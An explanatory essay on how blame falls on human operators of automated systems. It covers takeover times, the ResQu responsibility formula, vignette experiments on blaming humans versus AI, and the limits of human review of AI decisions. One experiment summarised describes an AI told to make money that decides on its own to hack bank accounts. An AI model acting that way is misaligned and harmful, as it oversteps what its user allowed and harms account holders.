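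These counts are small, and the 7 percent represents two answers out of 28. The pilots also chose their own level of automation, so those who chose more of it may have differed in other ways. A wandering mind doesn't prove that a pilot would have missed a failure, and these pilots seem to have let their thoughts drift mainly when flying didn't need their full attention. But they were flying a short, demanding arrival and knew that researchers were evaluating them. Casner and Schooler thought that minds would wander considerably more on a long flight.

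They later tested how well pilots monitor. The pilots missed 25 percent of what they were supposed to monitor, according to the University of California, Santa Barbara, where Schooler works. They missed things when they were interrupted, for example by calls from air traffic control. They also missed things when nothing interrupted them, because their unrelated thoughts then rose to as much as 50 percent. It is hard to call this negligence if experienced professionals perform this way when they know somebody is testing them.

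### How long drivers take to take over

Researchers have measured handoffs most thoroughly in driving. They usually count takeover time from the car's request to take control until the driver starts to do so. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. Drivers took over faster on average when the situation was urgent, when they had experienced another takeover earlier in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They were slower when holding a device or doing something that required looking away.

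*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on drivers taking over from automated systems, reports mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across 520 cases in the literature, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. In another 1,143 takeovers, from four car manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were probably trained testers who expected to intervene, which would make them a poor guide to how quickly ordinary drivers react.

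An average takeover time can also hide how many drivers react too slowly to avoid a crash. Suppose nine drivers each take over in 2 seconds and a tenth driver takes 9 seconds. The average is 2.7 seconds, and with three seconds' warning, only one driver crashes. If five drivers take 1.4 seconds and five take 4 seconds, the average is again 2.7 seconds, but half of them crash. An investigator who knows only the average can't tell these groups apart. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that most researchers still report averages.

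Martens and Zhang, two of the researchers behind the 129-study analysis, gave the same warning about its results in their presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020). Individual drivers could have been much slower than the averages, and the slowest responses are the ones that lead to collisions. Zhang and colleagues also found that the differences between drivers were larger when the average time was longer. Holding a phone may therefore delay the slowest drivers much more than the average driver.

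In two simulator experiments, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found that drivers needed eight to ten seconds after taking over from the automated system for their steering and speed to settle. A driver may therefore count as having taken over in under three seconds but still drive worse than usual for several more.

Some cars give less warning than any of these figures. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* (2025) tested two real cars in situations that their steering systems couldn't handle. On average, one car asked the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both times are shorter than the fastest group average in the review, 0.69 seconds. A driver who waited for the request was in much the same position as the freight yard monitor, with almost no chance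 of keeping the car in its lane. A driver who was already watching the road might have noticed the problem earlier, so drivers can be excused for reacting late to the request but not for looking at their phones.

### A formula for the operator's share

Takeover times apply to a single emergency, but many operators make the same kind of decision hundreds of times with a machine advising them. For these jobs, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposed a measure of how much the human contributes. Douer and Meyer wanted to test the assumption that a person who has the final word has real influence. They wrote that operators without real influence may become moral crumple zones.

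For an operator who responds to alarms, the formula is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome, such as whether the operator stops a machine, and Y is the automation's indication, such as whether an alarm sounds. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know the indication, and H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know it. Resp(Z) is therefore the share of the uncertainty that the automation leaves unresolved, which Douer and Meyer attribute to the human. It runs from 0, when the indication completely determines the outcome, to 1, when the outcome is independent of the indication.

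Calculating an entropy means multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its logarithm to base 2, adding up the results and reversing the sign. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1.

Suppose an alarm sounds in 10 percent of cases, and the operator acts on 80 percent of alarms and never acts without one. She then acts in 8 percent of all cases, so:

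H(Z) = −(0.08 × log₂ 0.08) − (0.92 × log₂ 0.92) ≈ 0.402

When there is no alarm, we know she won't act, so no uncertainty remains. When there is one, she acts with a probability of 80 percent, which has an entropy of about 0.722. Since alarms sound a tenth of the time:

H(Z|Y) = (0.1 × 0.722) + (0.9 × 0) ≈ 0.072

Resp(Z) ≈ 0.072 / 0.402 ≈ 0.18

The operator's share is about 18 percent. If she acted on every alarm, we could infer exactly what she did from whether the alarm had sounded. H(Z|Y) and her share would then both be zero, even though she pressed the button every time.

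### Following a better-informed machine

Sometimes an operator ought to follow every alarm. Douer and Meyer worked through the example of a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to fire to a human. They assumed that the human is rational, knows how good the machine is, and has some independent information. If the machine is more than twice as good as the human at identifying targets, the human's share of responsibility for the outcome falls below 20 percent. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero, because a sensible person mostly follows the machine's recommendations, even though she can overrule them at any time.

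The operator's share can be larger if she and the designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. When they weighed mistakes alike and the machine was three times as good as she was at recognising targets, her share was under 10 percent. It rose to between 40 and 50 percent when the evidence she required before firing differed from the machine's threshold by a factor of more than ten. An operator who cares far more than the designers about sparing civilians would contribute more, because she has a good reason to overrule the machine even when it recognises targets better than she does.

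Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the formula to a cheese factory in Israel. A sensor in each of its 30 milk containers triggers an alert when the container is empty, and the operator then starts an automatic cleaning cycle. About once a month, a faulty sensor triggers an alert for a full container. If the operator then starts the cleaning cycle, detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. He can check the container first, but this takes 15 minutes and, if the alert was correct, costs 750 shekels in lost production.

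The alerts were right 99.975 percent of the time. Operators estimated that they were right 90 percent of the time when judging for themselves whether a container was empty. These figures imply a 99.8 percent chance that the container is empty even when an operator suspects a false alert. In that case, the expected loss is about 11 shekels for cleaning the container and about 748 for going to look. The best policy is to obey every alert, which gives the operator a share of zero.

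The researchers then described a scenario to five people at the factory in which a worker obeyed a false alert during a busy morning and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought the worker bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance and quality managers largely agreed. In another scenario, the worker doubted an alert and went to check it, but it was correct. Most of the five thought he had acted properly, but the supervisor and the finance manager still held him responsible for the delay. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, and five people are too few to show how common such judgements are.

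### Why a causal share isn't a moral share

Suppose two people review a program's recommendations, all of which are sound. One reads each recommendation carefully before approving it, while the other approves them all without reading. The formula uses only what they did, so both score zero, even though only the careful reviewer would have stopped a bad recommendation. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the careful reviewer's way of deciding responds to reasons and the other's doesn't. If the careless reviewer approves a harmful recommendation, a score of zero is no defence, provided that reviewer had the time and information to catch it.

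A high score can be just as misleading, because the formula attributes to the operator everything the automation doesn't explain, including her mistakes. The operator who acted on 80 percent of alarms would score 18 percent whether she had skilfully ignored the false ones or slept through a fifth of them all. If she tossed a coin to decide whether to act on each alarm, her score would rise to about 35 percent. If she covered the alarm panel and pressed the button at random, it would be 100 percent.

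Douer and Meyer distinguish causal from moral responsibility and claim to measure only the first. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) also separates the share of responsibility an ideal operator would have from the share observed in real behaviour. Comparing the two would help in assessing the careless approver. If an ideal operator with the same information would have contributed 40 percent and she contributed nothing, she ignored something useful. If the ideal operator would also have contributed nothing, as at the cheese factory, she was right to follow the machine. The comparison still wouldn't show whether she ignored the information out of laziness or because her employer gave her ten seconds per case.

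The cheese factory also shows why an average isn't enough to judge a single accident. A full container lasts about four hours, and in the first scenario the supervisor had filled this one only half an hour before the alert, so the alert was almost certainly false. Given the factory's costs, checking the container is worthwhile whenever the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13 percent. Anyone who knew about the refill was therefore mistaken to obey this alert without checking, even though obeying every alert may be the best general policy.

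Whether the worker deserved blame therefore depends on what he knew. The supervisor had filled the container and then left the control room to do another job. He complained that the worker could have called him. That may be fair, but one could also ask why the control system didn't warn the worker that somebody had just filled the container. The score of zero doesn't show whether the worker should have called or whether the system should have warned him.

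Douer and Meyer designed their measure so that engineers can compare possible systems before building one. For events that have already happened, they describe a different model, in which a person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1). N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action made a difference. For the two nurses who both skipped the dose check, N is zero, so each scores 1. This model suits a single accident better, but it requires knowing what would have happened if the person had acted differently, which is often the point in dispute.

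### What simulators and models can show about a real operator

A simulator can show how many ordinary people would respond in time if it reproduces the operator's position closely enough, but many experiments reproduce it only in part. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes one such experiment, in which participants at TU Delft did a memory task while a simulated car drove at 100 km/h. After 30 to 60 seconds, the car prompted them to take over, with seven seconds left before a collision. They repeated this under different traffic conditions and with different tasks.

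Repeated takeover requests are a good way to test whether heavy traffic slows drivers down, but they show much less about how someone would respond after watching a machine work perfectly for forty minutes. The participants had little time to become bored and soon knew that a request was coming. Because earlier takeovers make people faster, the later trials probably make drivers look more capable than they would be the first time. Measuring real surprise means using each participant only once, which makes such studies expensive.

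Simulators can also make people look less capable than they are. Nobody gets hurt in one, so a participant may take her time. Zhang and colleagues called for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so. Urgency speeds people up, so drivers who take five seconds when they have ten may not need five when they have three. In the Uber crash, the car gave the operator no useful request to take over, so we can't use takeover times to determine how quickly she would have noticed the danger herself.

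The ResQu model has a different weakness, because it ignores time. It can give the same score to an operator who must approve each decision and to one who can only interrupt, if both have the same information and enough time to use it. The freight yard monitor didn't have enough time, so the model would overstate what she could contribute. It also assumes that the system and the operator stay the same, although operators' skills fade and they gradually come to trust a machine that rarely fails.

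A measurement of how much an operator can control is more useful as evidence about the role than about the person. If an engineer calculates before an accident that even an ideal operator would contribute almost nothing, the company can't honestly describe the operator as a safeguard. Similarly, a manufacturer whose car gives half a second's warning can learn from published research on takeover times that ordinary drivers will need more.

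The most direct evidence would come from staging failures during ordinary shifts and recording how many operators catch them. This avoids most of the problems with simulators, because the operators are doing their real jobs and don't know a test is coming. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing the number of failures would make operators distrust the system, so a company would have to stage them rarely and might need months to collect enough results. It would also have to accept that an operator could later use those results to show that most of her colleagues would have missed the same failure.

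## Experiments on whom people blame

Evidence that most operators would have missed the same failure helps an operator only if the people judging her take it into account. Psychologists have tested how people assign blame by asking volunteers to read a vignette, a short description of an invented accident, and rate how much each party is to blame. If some volunteers read a version with one detail changed, the difference in ratings shows how much that detail matters. Real accidents rarely allow this comparison because they differ in many ways at once.

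### When both drivers make a mistake

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues described cars with a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. In some scenarios, the main driver was steering correctly until the backup swerved and killed a pedestrian. In others, the main driver headed straight for a pedestrian and the backup did nothing, so both made a mistake. American volunteers recruited online rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers combined the two ratings, which were similar.

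When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver. In the first experiment, with 786 people, a machine that swerved wrongly received a blame score of 84, and a human who did the same received 87. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the human more. With a machine driving and a human as backup, the human scored 73 and the machine 57.

A human backup scored 74 for blame when the main driver was another human, so having a machine as a partner didn't add to the human's blame. Machines scored about 68 when two of them shared the driving, and 57 or less when one shared it with a human. Sharing the driving with a human therefore reduced the machine's blame without increasing the human's, which isn't quite what the metaphor of a crumple zone suggests.

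The second experiment added ordinary cars and fully automated ones. These were the average ratings when nobody steered away from the pedestrian:

| Car | Human in the car | Machine or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 76 | 36 |
| Human drives, machine is backup | 73 | 49 |
| Machine drives, human is backup | 70 | 60 |
| Fully automated car | 33 | 76 |

Participants blamed a person who was only supervising the car almost as much as one who was driving an ordinary car. They gave some blame even to the person in a fully automated car, who had no part in the driving. They considered the humans and the machines equally competent, so lower expectations of the machine don't seem to explain why they blamed it less.

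The journal version, by Awad, Levine and others (2020), added two experiments with vignettes that looked like newspaper articles. In the first two experiments, people had blamed the human more than the machine by an average of about 17 points out of 100. The gap was 11 points among 375 people who read the articles, and a very small 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Both groups read the same kind of vignette, and the drop between them is too large to be chance, so people who volunteer for online research probably react more strongly than the general public. Most demographic groups in the large sample still blamed the human more.

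Another result changed between the two versions. When the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, the 2018 version reported no difference between human and machine. The journal version, which analysed 389 people instead of 586 and used a slightly different statistical model, reported a gap of 3.6 points. The finding that people blame the human more when both make a mistake is fairly secure, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

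### Blame for what a driver could not do

These vignettes left open whether the human backup could have reacted in time. In another online experiment, researchers told 250 people with driving licences about a partially automated car that had driven itself successfully for a long time. The car then suddenly signalled its driver to take over, but she failed to do so and it crashed. Depending on the version, she had been paying attention, using the entertainment system, or letting her mind wander, for either seconds or minutes.

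Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower for awareness of the situation. The less aware they thought a driver was, the less able they thought she was to take control. But their ratings of her ability had no measurable effect on how responsible they considered her. They held her far more responsible than the car or its manufacturer, and they didn't shift blame to either when she was less able to act.

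Blaming the driver is reasonable if she was using the entertainment system, because she chose to stop watching the road, just as a drunk driver chose to drink. Blame is harder to justify if her mind had wandered, which happens even to airline pilots who know that researchers are testing them. Yet participants did not clearly distinguish between the two cases. Some might have answered differently if they had read the research on how badly people monitor machines.

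Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people hold a human more responsible when he could theoretically have taken control, even if he lacked the time or ability to do it. The American Council on Science and Health's *The Illusion of Control* describes one of their experiments, in which 454 Americans read about an autonomous car that injured a child by mistake. Only some of the cars had a manual override. When there was one, participants saw the human as more of a cause and thought more about what he could have done differently. Both reactions were associated with more blame.

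People who imagine the driver taking over in time assume he had seconds that he didn't have. The company's investigator in the freight yard made the same mistake when he judged the monitor by what an alert person could have done. A more charitable explanation for blaming the driver is that someone who uses a car with an override seems to have accepted a duty to use the override. The participants' thoughts about what the driver could have done point towards the first explanation. But blame could also have prompted these thoughts, because someone who already blames a driver will easily think of things he should have done.

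Arnestad and colleagues also found that people prefer to have a manual mode, even when the AI is more efficient and the manual mode costs extra. They would therefore pay for a feature that may do little except make others blame them after an accident.

An AI's correct warning can also make it easier to imagine that the human could have acted differently. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The jurors were more willing to hold the radiologist liable if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. This is fairer than blaming someone for not using an override that he couldn't have used, because the warning gave the radiologist a reason to look again. That reason is weaker if the AI often raises false alarms.

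### A test of tracking and tracing

A 2026 conference abstract, *In the loop, out of sync*, reports the most direct test of the ideas about control discussed earlier. In its first experiment, 260 people read about Astra, an AI system that a hospital used to decide how urgently patients needed care. Astra misclassified a patient, who died as a result. The story also mentioned the nurse who operated Astra, the IT staff who had designed it, and the hospital board that had commissioned it. In different versions, the nurse had to approve each decision (in the loop), could intervene when necessary (on the loop), or had neither role (out of the loop).

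Participants blamed the nurse about equally when she was in the loop and on the loop, and far less when she was out of the loop. The drop was more than 1.39 standard deviations (a measure called Cohen's d), and researchers usually call anything over 0.8 large. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also differed when the nurse was out of the loop (d above 0.73), presumably because people then looked to them for an explanation. Ratings of Astra barely changed.

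It makes sense to excuse a nurse who had no part in the decision. More surprisingly, participants distinguished little between a nurse who had to approve every decision and one who monitored the system and could intervene. A nurse who must approve each decision sees the one that goes wrong, while one who only monitors may not notice it. Participants seem to have cared much more about whether the nurse had an official part in the process than about what that part allowed her to do.

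The second experiment, with 520 people, used the same three roles but also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions or failed both. Failing both increased blame for the IT staff by roughly 0.3 standard deviations and for the board by roughly 0.4 (about 2 and 3 percent of the variation in ratings). It had no detectable effect on blame for the nurse.

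In the freight yard, a fair investigator had to bring in the people who set up the monitor's job and also describe accurately what the monitor could do. The participants did something like the first. They blamed the hospital board more when the system was badly designed, but they blamed the nurse just as much. Drawing a wide boundary around the controlling mechanism may therefore do little for an operator's reputation, because people can blame the board without blaming the operator less.

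Readers may have been right to go on blaming the nurse. If she could easily have seen that the patient was dying, the board's failure wouldn't excuse her. It would excuse her only if the bad design had also made the mistake harder for her to catch. Readers have little reason to lower her rating unless the vignette says how the design affected her job.

The experiment found no effect of bad design on the nurse's blame, but it could have missed a small one. About 260 people read each kind of vignette, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.17 standard deviations either way, so a reduction of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation could have gone undetected. A reduction limited to nurses who had to approve each decision would be even harder to detect, since only about a third of participants read about them.

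Even so, the nurse's blame probably didn't fall by as much as the board's rose. The experiment can't show whether tracking or tracing made the difference, because the system either met both conditions or failed both. The abstract lists more scenarios, with 3,700 participants in total, which may show whether the result holds beyond the hospital scenario.

### Adding a developer or dividing the machine

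In experiments by Carro and Lagnado (2026), reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants blamed the human less when other parties were brought into the story. In the basic vignette, a user tells an AI to make money, and it decides to do so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame at 74 out of 100 and the user's at 50. In a later experiment, the vignette added that the AI's developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants then judged the user less harshly, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

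Dividing the AI into parts had a similar effect. Carro and Lagnado described a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. Blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user's harmless instruction was the same. If this result is reliable, describing the same machine in more detail can change how much people blame a human.

Carro and Lagnado recruited different people for each experiment, which weakens the comparison. Those who read about the undivided AI were 38 on average, and those who read about the divided one were 45. Recruiting everyone together and randomly assigning them to the two versions would be a stronger test.

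Dividing the AI also made little difference when the user had ordered it to hack the accounts. When more parties are involved, people seem to reduce their blame much more for someone who contributed innocently than for someone who meant harm. This should reassure anyone who worries that examining more parties will let careless or malicious people escape blame.

Two differences between the studies may explain why the extra parties reduced blame for the user but the board's failures didn't reduce blame for the nurse. Every version of the hospital vignette mentioned the IT staff and the board, so bad design only made them look worse, whereas Carro and Lagnado added a party that readers hadn't known about. The nurse was also responsible for patients, while the user had only asked for money. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the nurse's job the same and leaving the board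 out of the story for half of the readers.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. A human who hacked accounts on an AI's orders scored 87 for blame, compared with 47 for an AI that did it on a human's orders. People probably assume a human can refuse. An operator who acts on a machine's bad recommendation may therefore get little sympathy, though hacking a bank is more obviously wrong than following most of the advice operators receive.

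### How operators judge themselves

The person doing the job may see her responsibility differently from how outsiders see it. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was human, and the other was either a human or an AI. The vignettes didn't make clear which member had caused the mistake.

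Across four experiments with about 1,800 people, participants held a human more responsible when their teammate was an AI. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points out of 100, with effect sizes from 0.24 to 0.71. It appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the human, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. The researchers attribute the difference to people seeing an AI as less autonomous, since it works within limits that humans have set.

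This differs from the result for cars, where human backups were blamed about as much whether the main driver was a human or a machine. In the car vignettes, readers knew that both drivers had made a mistake. In the bank case, they had to guess who had made the mistake, and they seem to have guessed that it was the human. The public is in a similar position just after an accident, which is when Elish expects moral crumple zones to form.

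The experiments all concern bank loans. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their hypotheses and analyses (publicly commit to them in advance), which left more room to choose the analysis that gave the clearest result. However, they found the same pattern four times, which makes a fluke less likely.

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants did a task instead of imagining one. They watched a simulated delivery drone get into ten difficult situations and had seven seconds each time to choose what it should do. A program greyed out unsafe actions, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from. The correct action was always available in the first nine situations, but in the last one every action led to a crash.

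Participants who had only one available action felt less responsible afterwards than everyone else. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. People with a single action could still reject it, but they rarely did, probably because doing nothing wouldn't have saved the drone. Although they felt least responsible, they made the best decisions, because the program had in effect decided for them.

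Faas and colleagues are inconsistent about whether these participants held the AI more responsible instead. They write in their summary that ratings of the AI didn't change, but their results include a difference between people with one available action and people with six. They are clearer that designers could be tempted to make an operator feel responsible again by adding a second option that is no real use to her.

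An operator who can only approve or reject a machine's suggestion is officially in the loop. Participants in this position in the drone experiment felt they had little control, whereas readers of the hospital vignette blamed a nurse equally whether she had to approve decisions or could intervene. This suggests that outsiders may blame an operator for a choice she didn't feel she had. Researchers could test this directly by showing observers the drone task and asking them to judge the person doing it.

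### When people blame the machine

Other experiments found that people blame the machine more. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, participants compared crashes involving autonomous vehicles with crashes involving human drivers and blamed the autonomous vehicles more in five of six scenarios. In an experiment reported in Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, participants held an AI driving assistant partly responsible for what happened, even though they insisted it was only a tool. They credited it for good outcomes more often than they blamed it for bad ones.

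An AI can also take blame off a human. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone*, studied conversations through a messaging app that suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, people put some of the responsibility on the AI and less on the person they had been talking to. This reverses Elish's pattern, in which blame falls on the human instead of the machine. Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI more if they see it as having a humanlike mind. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human*, they also blame the people involved less, and Joo warns that this could make AI a convenient scapegoat.

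These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments make different comparisons. Some compare a machine in one accident with a human in another, while others compare a human and a machine that shared control of the same car. Awad and colleagues found that a fully automated car scored 76 for blame and the person inside it 33, but a human who had to supervise the car scored higher than the machine. Someone can therefore think that self-driving cars deserve more blame than human drivers and still mainly blame the supervisor of a partly automated car.

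Blame also depends on who seems to have chosen the harmful act. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI more when it had decided to hack the accounts, and the user more when the user had ordered the hack. The messaging app suggested words that the human might not have chosen, so blaming it is understandable. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, used vignettes about driving, medicine and the military in which humans and machines acted independently of each other. In the first two experiments, people put more blame on whoever had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that was a human or a machine.

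*Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) suggests a more general explanation. In experiments on an AI that misclassified things, how much people blamed each party depended on whether they thought it was obliged and able to prevent the harm. But the licensed drivers described earlier blamed a driver no less when they thought she was less able to act. Perhaps a clear obligation can outweigh doubts about ability, so that people think a driver should have been able to take over because that was her job. If so, an operator is most exposed to blame when her employer gives her a clear duty to supervise but little means of doing so.

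It is also unclear what people mean when they blame a machine. Participants in the car experiments gave similar ratings to the car and to the company that made it, so some of them may have used the car to stand for the company. Others may have meant only that the car was a cause, as a storm can be to blame for a power cut. Someone who blames the machine in this weaker sense may not have considered that anybody designed it.

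### From vignettes to headlines and verdicts

The researcher who writes a vignette decides which parties to mention, and participants then judge all of them. After a real accident, a reporter makes that decision, and people may not read the whole article. Anyone who stopped halfway through CNN's article on Flight 447 would have missed the known fault in the speed sensors. Experiments in which every participant reads about an organisation, such as a hospital board, therefore probably overstate how willing people are to blame organisations after reading the news.

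Rating scales also let people blame everyone at once, whereas a headline usually has room for one culprit. If every reader of an accident report rated the driver's blame at 70 and the machine's at 67, the difference would be trivial, but all of them would name the driver when asked who was most to blame. Even the 2.6-point gap in the national sample could therefore matter if people have to choose, depending on how many of them blame the driver more. An experiment could test this by asking half of the participants for ratings and the other half for a single name.

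Awad and Levine expected juries to be biased towards absolving car makers when both the driver and the car make a mistake. But their participants answered alone after reading a few paragraphs, whereas jurors hear lawyers argue over the evidence, receive instructions from a judge, and have to reach a decision together. The Key Largo jury held the driver mainly responsible, but the punitive damages it awarded against Tesla hardly seem lenient. Experiments with mock jurors come closer to a real trial, though the participants know that nobody will have to pay.

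Employers have even less in common with the people in these experiments. A company that investigates its own operator may be liable for the accident and may need her back at work soon. It can look up how long she had been on shift and how often her colleagues make the same mistake, but it may have reasons to leave both out of its report. The nearest thing to evidence about employers is the answers of the five people at the Israeli cheese factory, who were judging an invented colleague.

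## Human oversight of AI

The employers who judge operators after a failure also decide beforehand how they work. An organisation that uses AI to assess loans, benefit claims or medical scans often has a person review the AI's proposals before acting on them. That person can prevent a lot of harm, but she can also become a moral crumple zone through ordinary office routine. The AI produces proposals faster than she can check them, she approves nearly all of them, and the software records her name beside each approval. When one turns out badly, the organisation can point to that record and describe the error as hers.

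Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that a required review step gives an organisation "both a legal defense and a moral crumple zone in a single structural move". They don't show that organisations add reviewers for this reason, and many probably add them in good faith. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe a more ordinary safeguard failure, in which people come to perform the steps of risk management as an end in themselves. Reviewers can then keep signing off long after they have stopped checking.

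### Ninety-six seconds per case

Suppose a benefits agency uses a program to propose whether to continue, reduce or stop each claimant's payments, and a reviewer receives 300 proposals in an eight-hour day. Even without breaks, she has only 96 seconds for each. A proper check, in which she opens the claimant's file and compares it with the program's reasons, takes six minutes, so she could properly check only 80 proposals a day.

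A reviewer who has eight hours to check 300 of a program's proposals could skim most of them and concentrate on those that look odd. If she spends ten minutes on each of 30 proposals, she has three hours left for the other 270, or 40 seconds each. This is sensible if wrong proposals tend to look odd, but a proposal may look normal even when the program has confused two people with the same name.

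Refusing a proposal may also take longer than approving it. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a ten-minute written explanation, refusing 12 proposals takes two hours and leaves 72 seconds to read each of the 300. Each refusal therefore makes her a little more likely to miss the next mistake. Often a manager will also ask why she is behind. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists productivity targets that reward quick acceptance among the things that undermine oversight.

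Now suppose that six of each day's 300 proposals are wrong and that she catches three. Over 220 working days, she stops 660 of the 1,320 wrong decisions the agency would otherwise have made, and signs the rest. She is a useful safeguard, but nobody complains about the decisions she stopped, and her reputation suffers for the ones she missed. Medsker and Virmani point out that people in her position do much of the correcting that makes an AI system look reliable, while the system gets the credit.

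When a claimant complains, an investigator spends an hour on one of the 660 files, finds a mistake that anyone could see within five minutes, and concludes that a careful reviewer would have caught it. A careful reviewer with five minutes for the file would have, but the operator had less time. Like the company's investigator in the freight yard, he has judged her by abilities she didn't have in that job. It would be fairer to put the file back among 299 others, give each of her colleagues all 300 to review in a day, and count how many catch the mistake.

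### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They divide it into monitoring, which means noticing and understanding signs of trouble, and intervention, which means being able to act on them. Based on their conditions and a similar list by Medsker and Virmani, a reviewer needs information, time, competence and the authority to refuse.

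Reviewers need more than the AI's conclusion. Medsker and Virmani think they should see why the AI proposes an action, what data it used, and whether anyone can reverse the action. Even then, some errors don't show up in a single case. If the benefits program is harsher on one ethnic group, each decision may look defensible, and the pattern will appear only when someone compares thousands of them. Gaube and colleagues therefore want some people to check individual outputs and others to monitor the system over days or weeks.

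Front-line staff may take the blame for patterns they couldn't have seen. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin, a lawyer who works on AI governance, writes that social workers using predictive programs are often the first to be blamed when those programs produce biased results. He doesn't give a figure for how often this happens.

A reviewer needs enough time for each case, not just enough on average. Competence includes knowing both the subject and how the AI tends to fail. Bainbridge warned that skills fade without practice, and a reviewer who only approves other people's decisions may gradually lose the ability to make her own. Htin wants hospitals to train staff in simulations where the diagnostic AI is wrong, because training on a system that works teaches people mainly to trust it.

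Medsker and Virmani insist that a reviewer's refusal must actually stop the system, and that a policy document saying so isn't enough. The reviewer must also be able to refuse without undue personal risk. Htin describes a social worker who is blamed for ignoring the data if she overrides a program's advice before a tragedy, and blamed for discrimination if she follows advice that turns out to be discriminatory.

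A reviewer needs time, information, expertise and authority, and having more of one doesn't make up for lacking another. An extra hour won't help a reviewer who can't see the data, and an expert with all the data can do little if her manager reverses every refusal. Adding a second reviewer may not help either. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an example in hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two official overseers, since each could assume that the other was checking.

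### How well oversight works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. He concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make faulty programs seem acceptable without fixing them. This is a moral crumple zone in public policy, because a government can defend a doubtful program by pointing to the official who approves its decisions.

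Gaube and colleagues cite more recent research in which human overseers missed wrong outputs, failed to intervene effectively, or introduced errors and biases of their own. Some people follow machines even when they have good reason not to. In a 2016 experiment that Htin describes, a robot guided people during a simulated fire. Every participant followed it instead of using a clearly marked safe route, even though it had malfunctioned earlier. However, people hurrying through an unfamiliar building are in a different position from professionals reviewing the kind of case they see every day.

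In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. But when people alone outperformed the AI, working together produced a gain. Reviewers therefore seem to help most when they have information the AI lacks, which fits Douer and Meyer's calculation that an operator can add little to a machine with much better information.

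Reviewers can still be useful. A person and an AI together can do worse than the better of the two but still better than the AI alone, which is what an organisation is left with if it dismisses its reviewers. The benefits reviewer catches only half of the errors, but this means that 660 people a year keep money they are entitled to.

Reviewers also produce information that nobody else has. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects an AI's mistake about one patient and reports it. Others in the hospital then notice a pattern, restrict the AI to certain groups of patients, and tell the supplier. None of this would have happened if the radiologist had been there only to sign.

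Organisations can make reviewers more useful by changing the order of the work. Htin suggests that a judge could write down her own reasoning before she sees a program's risk score, then reconcile the two if they differ. This would stop the score from influencing her first opinion. But it takes much longer than reading the score and agreeing with it, so it won't fit into 96 seconds. An agency that adopted this approach would have to hire more reviewers or give up some of the savings that made the program attractive.

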